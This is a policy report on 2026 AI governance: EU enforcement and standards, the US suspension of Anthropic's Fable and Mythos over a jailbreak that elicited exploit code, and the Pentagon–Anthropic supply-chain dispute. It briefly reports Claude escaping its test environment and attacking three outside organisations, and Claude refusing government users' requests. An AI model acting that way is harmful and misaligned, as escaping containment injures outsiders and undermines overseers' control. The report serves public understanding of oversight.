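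The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative until then, but it now expected companies to have their paperwork ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help its small staff learn what companies leave out of their reports.

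Its first serious test concerns the Hugging Face incident and a similar case from the summer, in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more information about both cases, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, Uuk reports.

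By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

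The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so the Act may not cover them, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. The code's signatories also commit to managing risks during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the exemption applies, the EU would have little power over dangers that arise before a release, as the summer's incidents did.

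If the Commission fines a company, the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Citizens have less power over the Commission. The European Parliament, which they elect, can dismiss the commissioners, but only all of them at once, and it is unlikely to do so over a bad decision about one AI model.

### Private committees write the standards for high-risk systems

In 2023 the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical products, CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for high-risk systems. A company can follow these technical standards to show that it complies with EU law. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.

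Experts appointed by the national bodies draft each standard. After a public consultation, the national bodies vote on the final text. The Commission then checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must treat it as complying with the matching parts of the Act unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must prove that the method is good enough. Following the code of practice does not give a company this presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

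Some of the questions these committees must decide are hard to call technical. Suppose a program that screens job applications shortlists 60 per cent of qualified men and 54 per cent of qualified women. It would meet a standard that allowed a gap of ten percentage points but not one that allowed five. Engineers can measure the gap, but they have no special knowledge of how much unequal treatment a society should tolerate. A committee could instead tell companies to choose and justify their own limits, but that would delegate the decision a second time.

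De Cooman (2025), in *La légitimité de la standardisation de l’équité par le Règlement (UE)*, discusses procedural fairness, such as accountability, separately from substantive fairness, such as non-discrimination. A committee could probably standardise procedural fairness with less controversy, because it can require a company to keep records and name a responsible manager without deciding how much discrimination is acceptable.

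### Who has a say in the standards

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public had a right to know whom the experts represented. It wanted the Commission to require the publication of experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes.

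The European Commission replied that, according to a survey of JTC 21, more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. But an independent expert may also work for industry clients, and outsiders cannot easily check. The Commission has no official figures on affiliations, and the standards bodies keep their working documents confidential. Their code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who else took part.

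Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses each have an organisation that takes part with EU funding. Some have real influence. The small-business organisation leads the group working on risk management, and the trade unions lead a group that tries to widen participation. That group reviews the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes to help outsiders follow the work. CEN and CENELEC said it had about 500 subscribers. But only the national bodies can vote on the final text.

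They also have to spread their money across many kinds of standards. The trade unions receive an average of €366,000 a year in EU operating grants for all their standards work, and the consumer organisation receives €1.37 million. The European Commission says EU funding covers most of their costs, but acknowledges that the length of the process, the expense and a lack of specialist skills still make it hard for them to contribute. A large AI company can pay several employees to attend meetings for years and treat this as a business expense.

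The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that turning a legal duty into a workable test takes detailed technical knowledge, and that companies are the standards' main users. The campaigners had proposed adopting the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude everyone who works for an AI developer. That is a good argument against a ban but a weak one against requiring people to disclose their interests, since an engineer could still explain how to test a system if the public knew who paid her salary.

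The Commission also pointed to its own checks on the private bodies' work. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work but do not vote or help write the standards. In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including technical requirements at the wrong level of detail. It also refused to accept an existing international standard for managing AI, because that standard was based on a different idea of risk from the Act's.

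The Commission cannot dictate the content of a standard. It can reject one that fails to meet the Act's requirements, but this power is limited when the Act requires only that risk be "acceptable". Once a standard is in force, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep it.

### What the courts and the Ombudsman decided

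In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The case, James Elliott Construction, arose from a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The court also held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail, so the Commission cannot treat the standards as a purely private matter.

Harmonised standards remained expensive and protected by copyright. In 2024, the court ruled in favour of two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked for copies of several standards, mostly for toys. It found an overriding public interest in letting people read them, because citizens should have free access to the law.

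These rulings give the public a right to read the finished rules, but not clearly a right to see how they were made. The European Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not law, so the public has no right to see them on that ground, and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. But the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants.

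Anjinho closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken real steps to hold the standards bodies to account and would properly review their work (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she urged the Commission to press the bodies to be more open. Her role was to judge the Commission's conduct, so she could not decide whether legislators should have given questions of fundamental rights to private committees.

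### The Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the standards, in April 2025, and then an extended one that August. This meant companies might have to obey the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 without the standards meant to explain them.

In 2026, partly because of this delay, the European Parliament and the member states passed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. It did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

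Elected legislators approved the delay, so it had a democratic mandate. But because the private committees had made slow progress, legislators had to choose between enforcing rules that companies did not know how to follow and making the public wait another 16 months for protection. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, criticises the Omnibus for a different reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she argues that it gives the EU more time without fixing this problem.

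The first standard, on how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems, came out in October 2026, and European Parliament Research reports that the rest are still in development. The Commission could write its own specifications instead, but in February it had no plans to do so. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, companies will have to judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and may not learn that a regulator or court disagrees until after they have acted.

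## The US executive decides: Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model under a published law. The US government had no comparable law in the summer of 2026, but it still forced two of the world's most capable models offline and delayed the launch of a third. At the same time, officials were designing a review process that they called voluntary, and they have not published its rules.

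### What the president ordered

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs how federal agencies use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones. Most of this order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. Section 3 deals with the release of frontier models and gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

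The first task was to develop a classified method of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, makes that determination after consulting other officials. This is a capability threshold like those in the developers' own frameworks, except that the government chooses it and the public cannot read it.

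The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask officials whether its model was covered, and let them examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose these partners together. Early access was meant to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. It does not limit how long partners may have the model before the public does.

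Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This only prevents officials from using Section 3 as the basis for a licensing system. They keep whatever powers other laws give them, as a later clause confirms. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the reviews could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review period was too short. The service, which advises Congress, also noted that federal policy had shifted from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. The threshold for a covered model depends only on hacking ability, so a model would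 not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because its developer could not control it.

### Fable and Mythos go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations for defensive work, as it had done with Mythos Preview in April.

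At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

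The department gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

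Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

This is an argument about marginal risk. If criminals could get the same help elsewhere, taking Fable offline would not have protected anyone from this technique. But officials may have feared that a technique that unlocked one minor ability would lead to others. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a way around a much wider range of safeguards eventually. The company was also judging its own product, and the Commerce Department did not publish an assessment, so outsiders had little to compare with Anthropic's.

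Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. It did want officials to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it complained that this one was not.

### The terms of return

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day, 19 days after access had ended.

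By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also wrongly blocks more requests from people writing and debugging software. The settlement therefore changed how much usefulness Fable's users give up for safety. Users had no say in this change or in Anthropic's original choice.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had forced a model offline over safeguards that its own experts rated highly.

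According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed, in return for the lifting of the controls, to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and provide staff and computing power for government testing.

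Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are secret, so neither the public nor Anthropic's customers can tell what would count as breaking them.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

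US law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department often imposes these requirements through private "is informed" letters to particular companies, for example to control semiconductor sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found nothing new in sending Anthropic such a letter, but called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

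The department relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, applies when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither is an obvious fit. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner.

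On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they read the 2018 law to require. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability and who would decide when Fable could return. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

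Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to say a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its chatbot. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department's rules distinguish between a program's source code, which people can read, and the version that computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version that computers run does not count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

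The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to cover remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that legislators thought the department needed new authority.

The government could reply that access can transfer some of a model's abilities, because a foreign developer can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this. However, this would be a better reason to restrict mass querying by rival developers than to cut off every foreign user. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so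 a court may no longer need to answer the question.

Officials had no law that allowed them to set a safety standard for AI models and block any that failed it. They used export controls instead, which did not match the danger because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, who lost access only because the company could not tell them apart from other users. Those cut off included American organisations that were using Mythos to defend their own systems.

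### OpenAI waits for clearance

On 26 June, the day some organisations got Mythos back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and officials had asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

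The government treated the two companies differently:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered the company to get a licence before serving any foreign national | Asked the company to start with a limited release |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Legal power cited | Export control law | None in OpenAI's announcement |
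| Immediate effect | Nobody could use either model | A small group of partners could use it |
| How long it lasted | 18 days until the controls ended | 12 days until the reported clearance |

After Anthropic's models went offline, many people wondered whether the government had singled the company out. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the request to OpenAI that this was becoming a policy for the whole industry. Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product without official approval. The system is *de facto*, or licensing in practice, if companies believe they need that approval even though no law requires it.

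A developer could believe this without receiving a direct threat. Suppose that delaying a launch by two weeks would cost it $50 million, while a later order taking the model offline would cost it $1 billion. If refusing the government's request raised the chance of such an order by 5 percentage points, the expected loss would be:

5% × $1 billion = $50 million.

At any higher chance, waiting would be cheaper. After 12 June, no developer could be confident that the chance was lower.

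Kessler made the threat fairly explicit at the July hearing. When Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order.

Taking part did not guarantee companies protection from those tools, however. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the Commerce Department still intervened. The framework was unfinished at that point, and its final version may offer companies more protection, but it is unpublished, so only people who have read it would know.

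### A framework that only companies could read

An official told CBS News that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August, but did not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

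The next day, officials discussed the framework in a closed meeting with representatives of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the companies were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may not have been finished. The White House confirmed that it would share those details only with companies that had attended.

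Officials also told the companies that they would not, for now, ask to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This spares their developers a delay but leaves a serious gap. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. A check before release therefore matters most for open-weight models.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was unpublished as of 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable before its release. No public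 version seems to have appeared by early December.

### The administration's case

Trump's order begins with a promise not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On this view, officials and developers who cooperate informally can deal with threats to national security sooner than a regulator could, and without slowing harmless products. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm about Fable, as The Wall Street Journal had reported, but insisted that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call.

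The administration did act fast. It intervened three days after Fable's release, and both companies were able to launch their models widely within three weeks. Congress could not have written a law in that time. If Fable's safeguards had been as weak as officials feared, a slower government might have acted only after an attack.

The government also has a good reason to keep part of the framework secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile governments could learn which abilities worried American intelligence most. The president also has a democratic mandate that Anthropic and OpenAI lack. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute that strongly opposes the administration's approach, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It adds that another administration might also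 have restricted Mythos.

But these arguments are better reasons for keeping the tests secret than for keeping the procedure secret. The government could withhold the test questions and still explain who makes a decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it. It is much harder for voters to hold a president responsible for a policy when they do not know what it is.

### Objections from left and right

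On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets and limited government, as well as left-leaning groups such as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. In their letter, available from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but argued that it still had a duty to disclose the standards, the structure and how the reviews work.

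They gave three reasons. The government would be the first to see extremely powerful models and could keep them from the public, so the public needed a way to oversee the government. Congress needed to read the framework while writing its own rules. And if only the largest companies knew the requirements, those companies could shape the rules to suit themselves and strengthen their hold on the market.

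Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same point about competition and notes that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. Those developers may have had less need to see it, because officials had said they would not test open-weight models yet. But officials could extend the reviews to open models later, and a small company cannot prepare for a threshold it has not seen.

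Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis and the October list of questions, worries most about abuse. A president could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner gives both as hypothetical examples, but the worry is reasonable because the public would have trouble detecting such favouritism if the choice of partners were secret.

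Some observers suspected such favouritism in June because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that it was not interested only in Anthropic. It may still have treated the two companies unequally, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after its own.

Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies rather than public rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how officials judged models and why they had restricted Anthropic's.

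The companies disliked the arrangement too. In late June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a written process. They had the most to gain from being among the few who knew the rules, so their complaint is some evidence that the uncertainty harmed even them.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies at the White House and announced that the government would now call AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign, and neither did Amazon, whose researchers had found the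 jailbreak.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave one of the clearest explanations of the agreement, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The companies made four promises:

- They will have strong internal controls and ways to detect problems.
- They will review the risks of their models internally.
- They will bring in outside auditors and evaluators.
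- Their boards of directors will independently review the auditors' reports.

Unlike the August framework, this accord is public. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and has no penalties. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the signatories left open turning it into law later. Zuckerberg called it a start that the whole industry could agree on.

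Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would generally prefer self-regulation to a new regulator. The commitment to outside audits does go beyond what California requires, and it starts sooner than the audits in Illinois. It also covers six of the most important developers, so a company that hires an auditor need not fear that its main American rivals will save money by not hiring one.

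However, the four promises cover how a company checks its models, and none limits the risk a model may pose. Two companies could keep all four and still disagree on whether the same model was safe to release. The government was much firmer in June, when it decided for itself that Fable was too dangerous to stay online.

### Deadlines from the Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the agreement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in mid-October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". By then, the public knew about the Hugging Face incident and the similar one involving Claude.

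The September document had no dates. On 3 December, the task force agreed some with the six companies, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
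| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan for technical safeguards, with dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company rules that those safeguards must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

Publishing the deadlines makes it easier for journalists and Congress to notice if a company misses one. But the promises are voluntary, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet all three December deadlines by appointing a team, signing a contract and announcing a timetable, without changing how it trains or releases models.

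## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets limits on government use

Three months before the Commerce Department forced Fable and Mythos offline, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. They had been negotiating how the military could use Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use it for anything lawful. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack a target without human involvement. They disagreed about who decides which government uses of AI are too dangerous. Judges have since disagreed about how the government may respond when a supplier refuses its terms.

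### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for them, so by January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

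In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the department. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

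Anthropic has more expertise on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. Suppose tests showed that a drone controlled by Claude attacked the wrong vehicle once in every 200 strikes. Anthropic's engineers would know best why this happened, and the air force would know best how often human pilots made the same mistake. But their expertise would not settle whether one wrong strike in 200 was acceptable. The argument about surveillance, that legislators have left a gap in the law, is even less technical. It may be true, but building a model gives a company no special authority to fill the gap.

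Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the company's restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

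Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

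Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. This suggests that its competitors accepted the department's terms, but he had a reason to exaggerate in a negotiation. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", so OpenAI may have sought some protection too. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business.

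### Two laws against sabotage

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from its own systems and stops contractors from using that supplier's products in their government work. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls Anthropic's designation unprecedented. Mayer Brown (2026) explained in March that Anthropic had to bring two cases because the department designated it under two laws with different procedures for court review.

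| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the adversary or person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
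| What the law protects | The Defense Department's national security systems | Information technology used by federal agencies |
| Who must receive notice | Committees of Congress | The supplier, which can respond, though officials may delay this in an emergency |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

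Both laws require officials to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared attacks on military computer systems through a globalised technology industry. The department's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

### The California court finds retaliation

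On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also found that the designation violated the 2010 law, and that the law gave Hegseth no power to make contractors cut all ties with a company. She accepted that the department was free to choose its AI suppliers and rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim.

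The government based its justification on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

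The remaining question was whether the department could trust Anthropic. Michael complained in his memo that the company had engaged with the department "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. The government would probably not have done either if it had truly feared sabotage.

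Justice Department lawyers had a better argument. They said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot check them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Tests can miss hidden behaviour, but this is true of every developer's models, so it does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's.

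Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, a designation that only the appeals court in Washington may review. On 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

### The appeals court sides with the Pentagon

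In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to keeping judges out of military procurement during an armed conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that those losses could reach hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

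In September 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The majority thought this left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

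The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it believed the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the decision and then given it a fair opportunity to object.

Lin had seen much less danger in similar events. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the overseas operation while talking to a software supplier, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

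The majority's point about training is more persuasive than the fear that Anthropic might secretly switch Claude off. Anthropic teaches Claude general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, and nobody can be certain how a model will apply them in a war. But Claude would still have had that training if Anthropic had signed the department's contract. If the training made Claude too dangerous to use, it is odd that the department was still trying to reach a deal. The government might answer that a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" is more likely to fix unwanted refusals.

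Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said that she did not "see any evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Malice matters because both laws list sabotage and malicious functions before their broader phrases. If "otherwise manipulate" covers only similar acts, a company that openly states its limits does not seem to fall under it. But the phrase could include the training of almost every AI model if it covers any deliberate influence over how a product works.

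Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court's majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for government contractors.

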